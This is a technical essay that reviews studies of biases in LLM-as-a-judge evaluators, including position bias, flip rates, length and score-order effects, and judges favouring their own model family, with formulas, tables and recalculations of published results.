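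A discriminative test would catch a judge this extreme, because it would keep choosing the first response even after the tester had spoiled it. A weaker bias is harder to catch. Let p be the advantage of coming first, in points of quality. Ignoring noise, the judge picks the first response when:

first response's quality − second response's quality + p > 0

Suppose p is 0.5 and both responses deserve a 4. If the tester spoils the first one so that it deserves a 1, the judge correctly picks the second and passes the test. But if the first response deserves 3.8 and the second 4.1, the judge picks the worse one, whatever the layout. Swapping the order exposes the bias because the better response then wins. The winner changes for every pair whose responses differ by less than p, so the bias does the most harm when the responses are close in quality.

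### What five tools and audits cover

Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges has three parts, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Teams should run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. They should compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using statistics that correct for chance. They should also use several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or running at least two different models on the same output.

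The biased judge in the first example would pass the repeat test. Splitting its grade into separate criteria wouldn't necessarily help, since the average of several scores that are each a point too high is also a point too high. A second judge from another family could expose the bonus if the two judges disagreed mainly about the first family's responses. Two judges from the same family might both give the bonus and agree. The guidance warns that judges can overrate related models and that reversing the order of two options can change the verdict, but Lagonsin describes no specific test for either problem.

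*Konkord* (Abadi, 2026), an open-source Python package that ranks models by pairwise comparison, deals with both problems. It shows the judge every pair in both orders, records a tie if the verdicts conflict, and reports the flip rate. It also rejects any judge from the same provider as a model in the ranking, even if the user reaches that judge through a routing service. The user labels a sample of pairs without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdicts, and the package reports Cohen's kappa between the user's labels and the judge's verdicts. A run with 150 judgments cost well under a dollar, but the labelling takes an hour or two.

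Abadi's two published runs, one on Python code and one on customer support replies, show why the flip rate is worth reporting. The judge's agreement with the human labels differed substantially between the runs, but it was similar on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A reader who saw only the overall agreement might have concluded that the judge was worse at one of the subjects.

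*Konkord* has no repeat baseline, though. An undecided judge can change its verdict between two identical calls, and the package would count such a change as position bias. Rejecting related judges avoids family preference but doesn't measure it, and the provider's name doesn't always show which models are related. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, for example, is a Meta model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of R1.

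The table compares these two with RAND's harness, JudgeSense, and Norman and colleagues' audit of 21 judges. A dash means the described design does not include the test. "Warning only" means Google's guidance mentions the bias, but Lagonsin reports no test for it.

| Test | RAND's harness | JudgeSense | 21-judge audit | Google's guidance | Konkord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes | – | – | Warning only | – |
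| Response paraphrase | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Instruction paraphrase | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Length | Yes | Balanced items | Yes | Warning only | Agreement by length |
| Repeats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Calibration | Synthetic scores | Human labels | Human labels | Human labels | Human labels |
| Position | – | Both orders | Both orders | Warning only | Both orders |
| Family | – | – | – | Warning only | Related judges excluded |

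None of the five measures whether a judge favors responses from its own model family. The calibration row also overstates what the tests cover, because comparing verdicts with human labels measures accuracy and doesn't always show whether a score of 4 matches the rubric's definition. Only RAND's harness generates responses for each level of the scale.

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. Norman and colleagues correlated the judge's verdict with the difference in length between two responses, and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik tested five of the same judges on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. Three favoured the longer version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12).

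The near-zero correlations are hard to explain. Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench, where people usually preferred the longer response. A judge that agrees with people on more than 80% of untied pairs should therefore favour longer responses at least somewhat, even if it judges only quality. The audit's calculation may have missed a real preference for length.

Broader tests of judge bias existed before these five. Dev and colleagues' harness paper cites the CALM framework, which Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024 to quantify a wide range of biases, including position and length. Soumik's more recent framework covers four kinds of bias. Its 375 test pairs include a round robin of responses by different models, the kind of data needed to test for family preference.

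### What RAND's harness leaves out

On RAND's page for the harness, Dev and colleagues list five known concerns about LLM judges: sensitivity to the prompt, a preference for long responses, self-preference (a judge's tendency to favour its own output), miscalibration and hallucination. None of the tests RAND documents measures self-preference or position bias. None rewords the judge's instructions either, so the tests only partly cover sensitivity to the prompt.

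A plausible reason for leaving out position bias is that the harness gives the judge one response or transcript at a time, so there is no first or second response to prefer. Self-preference can still raise a single score, but a test for it would need responses from several model families, preferably to the same requests, and human labels to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. Many users probably don't have a dataset like that.

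A user who does have one could do part of this check with the existing software. The harness already compares the judge's scores with expected ones, so the user could run it separately on each family's responses and compare the errors. The default accuracy figure would not be enough, because it doesn't show whether a wrong score was too high or too low.

### Related models in RAND's experiment

Family preference could also have affected RAND's own results, because the judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and related models helped prepare the test items. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses unless the paper states otherwise, and it edited them for the three benchmarks with single responses. Gemini 3 Pro checked the edited items, with GPT-4o mini taking over when Gemini returned a safety error.

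The overlap was closest on AgentHarm, where GPT-4o edited the transcripts and was also one of the judges. People revised 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training had limited its edits, but only two of the 16 that were supposed to pass. GPT-4o was therefore grading a different mixture of its own edits and human ones in each group.

This overlap might have led GPT-4o to score text by GPT-4o mini more generously than the other judges did. It might also have led Gemini 2.5 Pro to agree more often with the expected verdicts, because a related model had approved the items.

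Neither effect is obvious in the results. GPT-4o had the most exact matches on the synthetic essays, but Llama was close behind, and no model from its family helped prepare them. Gemini came third. On AgentHarm, Llama tied with GPT-4o.

These results don't rule out family preference either. Extra points for a related model's text can raise or lower a judge's accuracy, so accuracy is a poor way to detect them. The experiment did not control for the relationship between the judges and the models that prepared the items. Dev and colleagues could check whether this relationship matters by having models from other companies make the same edits and seeing whether the differences between the judges change. PERSUADE is a partial exception because students wrote the original essays, but GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases.

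### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Invariance tests usually compare only the verdicts, so they also miss changes in the reasons a judge gives. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, studied this at the software company Workday, using one simulated application that wrote performance reviews and another that wrote statements about a worker's career goals. Four models produced 320 texts and judged every text 90 times at a temperature of zero. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and gave a reason each time.

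The verdicts agreed on more than 99% of repeats. To measure the stability of the reasons, Shergadwala grouped those that cited the same evidence:

reasoning stability = runs in the largest group / all runs

| Question about the text | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
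| Does the review mention at least two project examples? | 96% |

The judges kept giving the same verdict on the word limit but cited different word counts, such as 185 and 192, so they evidently weren't counting reliably. A developer who looked only at the verdicts would not know this, and the judge might fail on a text close to the limit. Shergadwala recommends checking word counts and other exact rules with ordinary code.

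Some of the low figures are consistent with good judging. Counts of 185 and 192 both support the correct verdict if the text has 188 words. A judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next may have two good reasons to call a statement action-oriented. The score also depends on the number of runs. For the word limit, it was 33% with five runs, when the largest group had to be at least 20%, and 19% when all 90 runs were combined.

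This experiment also produced much of the data needed to test for self-preference, because each model judged its own texts and the other three models' texts. But Shergadwala measured how often verdicts repeated, not how often texts passed, and averaged the results over all 16 combinations of judge and author. A judge that always passed its own texts and failed all others would have scored 100% for stability.

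## Position bias in a comparison of 21 judges

Few judges always pick the first response, so a tester needs many comparisons to measure how strongly a judge favours one position. In a study published in June 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, all at a temperature of zero.

The study had three separate protocols. To measure agreement, the researchers compared each judge's single verdict on each item with the benchmark's label. To measure consistency, they showed 17 of the judges the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times, in both orders. To test for bias, they showed all 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured any preference for a position or for longer responses.

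### Position bias and flip rate

Norman and colleagues define position bias by how often the first response wins when the judge sees every pair in both orders:

position bias = |share of verdicts for the first response − 0.5|

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. The two measures can differ widely.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and never declares a tie. On 80 pairs, it picks the same response both times, so each position wins once. On ten pairs it picks whichever response comes first, and on the other ten whichever comes second. The first position wins 80 + 20 = 100 of the 200 verdicts, so the position bias is zero, even though the judge's choice flipped on 20% of pairs. If all 20 flips had favoured the first position, it would have won 120 verdicts, for a position bias of 0.10 and the same flip rate.

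In general, let F be the share of pairs on which the first position wins both times, and S the share on which the second position does. Without ties:

position bias = |F − S| / 2

flip rate = F + S

Position bias therefore measures how lopsided the flips are, and it can never exceed half the flip rate.

### Results for individual judges

The table shows 11 of the 21 judges. The last column gives the share of repeated runs that matched the judge's own majority verdict.

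| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Runs matching majority, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 97.5% |
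| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 98.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | – |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges on MT-Bench and also the two most biased, a pattern Norman and colleagues call the consistency-bias paradox. A developer who checked only repeatability would have ranked them first.

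MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen, but its position bias was about a tenth as large because its flips went in both directions. Some of those flips were probably noise. MiniMax judged each pair three times, and 5.7% of its runs differed from the majority. When one of the three runs differs, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two identical calls would disagree on about 11% of items. If the flip rate compares single runs, noise could explain 11 of the 18 percentage points in MiniMax's flip rate. By the same calculation, it could explain nearly all of Kimi's flips but at most one of Qwen's 19 points.

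Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias, at 0.002, but it was not among the 17 judges in the consistency test. Without its flip rate, we can't tell whether order hardly affects it or its flips cancel out.

For nine of the 17 judges, the published position bias is also more than half the flip rate, which should be the maximum. Qwen's limit is about 0.095, but the paper gives 0.192. Ties can push the bias above this limit, but Qwen would have needed to declare a tie in at least 19.5% of its verdicts, and even that would be enough only if every flip had favoured the second response. The published figures may instead be twice what the formula gives. Halving them would leave no judge more than 0.003 above its limit, which small differences between the two sets of runs could explain. The doubling wouldn't affect the ranking of the judges, but Qwen's favoured position would have won about 60%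 of the time, not 69%.

### Harder questions and suppressed reasoning

Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, than on MT-Bench. The median flip rate was 17% on JudgeBench and 9% on MT-Bench. A judge that cannot identify the correct answer has little basis for choosing except superficial cues such as order. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were right on about 96% of the JudgeBench items, flipped on only 2%.

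Flips limit accuracy on this benchmark. Ignoring ties, each flipped pair produces one right verdict and one wrong one, so GPT-4o mini's 38% flip rate alone lowers its accuracy by 19 points.

Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But to keep the judges comparable, the researchers had turned reasoning off for the other two, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and allowed Gemini only a little. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether reasoning reduces position bias.

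### The near-zero length bias

The audit's correlations between verdict and length, all below 0.011, are smaller than would be expected even from judges that ignore length. Even with all 2,391 pairs judged in both orders, chance would give a typical correlation of at least 0.014, but 17 of the judges were below 0.005.

A mistake in the calculation could produce this pattern. If the software recorded verdicts by position but did not reverse the length difference when it swapped the responses, a preference for long responses would look positive in one order and equally negative in the other, and the two would cancel out. Until someone recalculates the figures from the individual verdicts, they are poor evidence that length bias has disappeared.

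### Why raw agreement exceeds kappa by so much

Correcting for chance alone seems too small an adjustment to explain the gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Ties probably explain much of the rest. The raw figure excludes them, but Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one-third, which implies three possible labels, so the kappa almost certainly includes them.

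Their explanation is that raw agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48 when chance agreement is one-third. But for 85%, the kappa formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require raw agreement of about 65%.

That is close to the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on MT-Bench with ties included. Without ties, agreement was 85%. Chance agreement is 33% with ties and 50% without, so the kappas are 0.49 and 0.70. Correcting for chance accounts for 15 points of the 36-point drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.49, and including ties accounts for the other 21.

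RewardBench has no tie labels, so it provides a check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 95.6%, which implies a kappa of about 0.91 with balanced labels, close to the published 0.90. More than half of the gap on MT-Bench therefore probably comes from comparing two different sets of items. The low kappas reflect real disagreement between judges and people, but much of it is about which pairs are ties.

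### The minimum validation protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar statistic beside raw agreement.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at a temperature of zero, with caching turned off so that the software doesn't return a saved answer.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
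5. If the repeat reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The fourth step has good support in their data. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

The protocol should also require the flip rate, which needs no extra calls once the judge has seen both orders. MiniMax has a position bias far below the cutoff but names a different winner on 18% of pairs when the order is swapped. The cutoff is also generous, because by the stated formula a judge could change its verdict in favour of the first response on almost 20% of pairs and still meet it.

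### Why noise cannot reverse more than half the pairs

A high flip rate can come from noise or from order, but above 50% noise is no longer a sufficient explanation. Suppose a judge picks response X over response Y with probability p, whichever comes first, and makes each choice independently. It flips if it picks X and then Y, or Y and then X:

flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

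The subtracted term is never negative, so the flip rate is at most one-half, which it reaches when the judge is guessing. Mixing easy and hard pairs doesn't change this limit, because an average of rates that are at most one-half is also at most one-half.

If order matters, let a be the probability of picking X when it comes first and b the probability when it comes second. The flip rate becomes:

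a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = ½ − 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

This exceeds one-half only if a and b are on opposite sides of one-half, meaning swapping the responses changes which one the judge is more likely to choose.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) reports an average flip rate of 55.4% for four open models that judged pairs of responses to 194 prompts in both orders. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. Noise alone would be expected to produce a flip rate of at most 50%. Gemma is far above that limit, but Yi is only about two standard errors above it, and allowing for the six pairs from each prompt would probably reduce that margin.

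Awuni and colleagues say that the flip rates of Llama and Qwen cannot distinguish noise from a mild position bias, but the first response's win rate can. Over all four judges, the first response won 77.8% of the time, a position bias of 0.278. That is about the maximum possible, half the average flip rate (0.277), so nearly every flip must have favoured the first response. Noise would have favoured the second response equally often. Order is therefore the main cause of flips for all four judges, including the two with flip rates below 50%.

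Awuni and colleagues also calculate what the flip rates would imply if a judge ignored the content and picked the first response with a fixed probability q. The flip rate would then be q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = 0.88 for Gemma and 0.63 for Yi. But a judge with q = 0.63 would also pick the second response in both orders on 14% of pairs, and the panel's figures allow for few such cases. Yi more likely follows the content when one response is clearly better and picks the first when the two are close in quality.

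The closeness of the pairs may also explain why Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 47.3% of pairs here, while the similar Llama 3.3 70B flipped on only 7.7% of the MT-Bench pairs. MT-Bench includes very uneven pairs, such as answers from GPT-4 and an early 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made a deliberately hard test by generating both answers in each pair with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 kept its verdict on only 65% of those pairs, and the first version of Claude on 24%. A flip rate depends on the pairs as well as the judge, so rates from different test sets are not directly comparable.

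### What swapping the order repairs and discards

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise call a tie. Awuni and colleagues average the two verdicts, so each response gets half a point if the winner changes with the order. If a judge always picks the first response, both methods score every pair as a tie, and neither model benefits from its position.

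Swapping the order of the responses cannot recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given. Suppose model A's responses are slightly better than model B's on 100 pairs, but by less than the advantage of coming first. The judge prefers whichever response comes first in all 100 pairs, so the result after swapping is a draw. This is fairer than a 100–0 win for the model that came first, but it hides A's real lead.

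Flips also shrink the leads that survive. If A wins 70% of the pairs on which the judge is consistent, and the judge flips on 55.4% of all pairs, A's average score is:

0.446 × 0.70 + 0.554 × 0.50 = 0.59

A judge that never flipped would have produced 0.70 if the other pairs were similar. Two judges can therefore agree on every clear case and still produce very different leads. In Awuni and colleagues' data, 62.3% of the averaged scores were neither clear wins nor clear losses.

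Judging each pair only once, in a random order, takes less compute. Over many pairs, position bias then favors neither model on average, but individual verdicts stay biased, and the tester can't identify which ones. This method may be acceptable for a leaderboard but is a poor way to label training data.

### Whether stronger judges are less biased

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026) examined judge upgrades using eight judges, four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 model flipped its verdict on 32.0% of them, and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%. The correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957.

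That correlation comes from only two model families and one dataset, so it could partly reflect other differences between Qwen and MiniMax. But Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges from a much wider range of companies, and those judges' JudgeBench results also work out to a correlation of about −0.9. Part of both correlations is arithmetic, since flips limit accuracy. Still, both studies suggest that the better a judge is at a task, the less order affects its verdicts on that task.

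A newer release can be more biased than an older one. MiniMax M2.7, the newest of the four MiniMax models, flipped on 14.7% of the LLMBar pairs, the highest rate of the four. Norman and colleagues found a position bias of 0.083 for GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. A developer who upgrades a judge should therefore measure the flip rate again.

### Order effects when the judge scores one response

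In pointwise grading, the judge sees only one response, but the order of lists in its prompt can still affect the result. The prompt may list a description of each score from 1 to 5, or several criteria.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, without changing what each score meant. This changed 19% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and up to 46% of Qwen3 8B's. The study did not measure how often scores change when the same prompt is repeated, so some of these changes may be noise. Reordering did not necessarily make the judge worse, since GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on one benchmark rose from 0.57 to 0.59 when the order was random.

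*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design, which separates a score's position from its meaning by listing the scores in ten orders, with each score appearing equally often in each place. A judge unaffected by order would choose each of the five places 20% of the time. On a set of summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-oss 20B chose the first place 28% of the time and the last 17%, while GPT-oss 120B was nearly even. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference.

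When six judges scored a text on several criteria in one prompt, a criterion's position in the list also significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

These shifts can change which response ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt in two ways, using scores from one fixed order of the score descriptions and scores averaged over the ten orders. The top response differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those differences may only be broken ties, since whole-number scores from a fixed order often tie and averages rarely do.

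Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on the rating scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the reversed scores back to the original scale and subtracted the resulting agreement from the judge's agreement on exact repeats, much as JudgeSense does. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Agreement fell most for Gemma 4 31B on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, from 95.6% to 62.3%. A reversed scale may also be harder to use, because people and models are used to higher numbers being better. The study has no human baseline to show how many mistakes to expect.

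Averaging over several orders is a practical remedy. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, using three different orders produced 70% of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders gave, while repeating a single order ten times produced only 8%. Kim and colleagues found that averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales raised accuracy in 17 of 21 settings on benchmarks with pairwise labels, although part of that gain may come from breaking ties.

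RAND's harness could support a test of this kind even though it shows the judge one response at a time. Users supply the rubric as a text file, so they could run the same responses with the score descriptions in three or four orders, add exact repeats, and compare each judge's verdicts across the runs.

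## Favouritism towards models of the same family

Family preference is a judge's bias towards responses from related models as well as its own, as when a Claude Opus judge scores Claude Sonnet's responses too highly. Self-preference covers only the judge's own responses. Both are hard to measure because the favoured responses may really be better.

The obvious measure of favouritism is how often a judge picks its own response over a rival's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) calls this the self-preference ratio, and warns that it does not distinguish harmful favouritism from correctly choosing the better response. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank the answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals'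 answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. But the eight judges together ranked Opus first and Qwen last, so these percentages mostly reflect the quality of the answers.

### Comparing judges on the same candidate

Awuni and colleagues designed their panel of older open models to separate favouritism from quality. The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families supplied the answers as well as the judges, and every judge compared every pair of families:

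194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

A judge's support for a family is the average number of points the judge gives that family's answers, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Each comparison is worth one point in total, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5.

Picture the results as a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each family of candidates. Let b be a family's quality advantage, meaning how far its average support from all four judges lies above 0.5. Let g be the extra support it gets from its own family's judge. Then:

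own judge's support = 0.5 + b + g

One way to look for bias is to stay in the judge's row and compare its support for its own family with its support for the others. The row averages 0.5, so the other three families average 0.5 − (b + g)/3, and the difference is:

row contrast = 4/3 × (b + g)

This contains b, so a strong family makes its judge look biased and a weak family makes its judge look fair.

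The alternative is to stay in the column and compare the four judges' support for the same family. The column averages 0.5 + b, so the other three judges average 0.5 + b − g/3, and the difference is:

column contrast = 4/3 × g

The quality advantage has cancelled out. The table gives both contrasts, with the row contrasts for Llama and Gemma calculated from the published support figures:

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the others | Other judges' support for it | Row contrast | Column contrast |
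|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges each gave their own family 0.076 more support than the other judges gave it (the column contrast). The row contrast, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. The row contrasts correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength, and the column contrasts at −0.24.

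The average column contrast is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The row contrasts have the same average, because the quality advantages add up to zero across the four families. The row method gives the correct average but attributes the favouritism to the wrong judges.

Most of the 6.7 points come from a judge favouring its own family. An average judge gave its own family 55.1% of the available points, about five percentage points more than an impartial judge would on average. The other 1.7 points arise because the comparison judges also favour their own families, which leaves less for everyone else.

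### Checking the result against people

The column contrast controls for the quality that the four judges recognise on average, but it can't show whether the family's own judge or the other three are closer to the truth. Awuni and colleagues therefore had three people label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one annotator under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.48).

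The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support from several factors, including whether judge and author share a family. On the pairs with an agreed human label, the same-family coefficient was 0.370 without the label as a predictor and 0.382 with it. Adding the label should have lowered the coefficient if judges favoured these answers only because they were better. The result suggests that quality does not explain the favouritism, but it is not decisive, because the two people who labelled the pairs often disagreed. Their label is therefore only a rough measure of quality and may miss small differences between answers.

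A repeat with smaller judges and full-precision weights gave almost the same average, 6.6 points. Awuni and colleagues say that no judge in the panel graded its own text, which suggests that the smaller models wrote the answers and the larger ones judged them. If so, the small judges in the repeat were grading their own answers, and that run measured self-preference. The size of the effect also depends on the choice of judges, since removing the Qwen judge lowers the average from 6.7 points to 3.7.

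The choice of judges affected who won. A panel with one judge related to a candidate changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel of one judge per family. Favouritism probably explains only part of this, because any change of judges alters some close verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. A panel of only Gemma judges changed 58.3%, but Gemma judges were also the most affected by the order of the answers.

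### A regression with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores from the start. Their regression is roughly:

judge's score = severity + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias + noise

The severity term accounts for a judge that gives low scores to every model, and the sensitivity term for one whose scores change more or less with quality than people's scores do. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own responses, and the family term only to responses from other models in its family. In the paper's example, sensitivity is 0.8 and self-bias is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both the judge's response and another model's, the judge gives its own response 0.65 and the other 0.40.

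Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral wrote 5,364 responses to 596 prompts and scored their own and one another's responses. Three trained annotators also scored each response on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses too high. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low, especially on whether they stuck to the source text.

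The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about the size of the self-bias they found.

Noise in the human scores could make strong models look more biased than they are. If the annotators miss part of a response's quality, the regression cannot adjust for it, and higher scores from the judge for that part may look like favouritism. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The GPT and Claude biases remained when scores from an outside model family replaced the human ones, so annotator noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

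### Results that differ by task

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a benchmark of requests that put children at risk. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 decided whether each response was acceptable. The researchers fitted a regression to 7,489 verdicts, with separate terms for each judge's strictness and each responding model's failure rate. Like the column contrast, this removes differences in quality that the judges agree on.

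The odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the response. A response with a 50% chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have about a 41% chance under a related one. The paper calls this a same-family effect, but the five models whose responses were included in the regression apparently each came from a different family, so it actually measures self-preference.

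Claude Opus's judgements carry 70% of the weight in the benchmark's final grade, and the two Claude models tested had the lowest failure rates. This could reflect favouritism, but the ranking stayed largely the same when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed Opus from the judging panel.

Some judges are harsher on their own family. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used three large models to compare advice to writers, some of it by smaller models from the same families. They calculated a column contrast for the share of comparisons each family won:

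| Judge | Gemma's feedback | Llama's feedback | Qwen's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +3.8 | −5.1 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.2 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.4 | +2.4 | −2.8 |

Each figure is the judge's result minus the average of the other two judges, in percentage points. Qwen's judge marked its own family down by 2.8 points, but Qwen 2.5 favoured its own family by 7.6 points in Awuni and colleagues' panel. So favouritism measured on one task may not carry over to another. Stahl and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the 2.8-point result could also be due to chance.

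The Llama column shows a weakness of the method when there are few judges. Llama's judge appears to favour Llama by 2.6 points, but Qwen's judge rated the same feedback almost as highly. Gemma's judge was the unusual one, rating it far lower.

### Objective criteria

One might expect favouritism to disappear when the criteria leave no room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges from five families. In one experiment, models wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and the judges decided whether each program would pass each of its tests. Running the program gives the right answer. The researchers looked only at failed tests and calculated:

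ratio = share wrongly passed for the judge's own programs / share wrongly passed for unrelated models' programs

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The family ratio replaces the judge's own programs with those of its relatives:

| Judge | Own programs | Relatives' programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 1.2 |
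| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed a faulty program by an unrelated model, and dividing by a very small number gives a large ratio. Mistakes by a model that programs well are also harder for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard the 12 judges found them, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15, which is still high.

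A large ratio can come from repeated errors as well as from a judge's partiality to its own work. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem, it will write the wrong program, and it may misread the problem the same way when it judges that program. A related model could make the same mistake. The effect on the scores is the same as that of partiality, but telling the judge to be impartial would not fix it.

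On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most self-preference ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11. The Llama judges showed no such favouritism. HealthBench has no answer key for these responses, so the judges were compared with a majority vote of five models, which is a weaker standard than checking responses with a program.

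### Current frontier judges

Ansari and colleagues' medical study has the most recent judges. Its main measure uses the same idea as the column contrast:

places gained = answer's average rank from the other seven judges − its rank from its author

A positive number means the author placed the answer closer to first than the others did.

| Judge | Places gained | Average rank from all eight judges | Rivals ranked below own answer |
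|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 4.30 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 3.37 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 3.92 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 99.4% |
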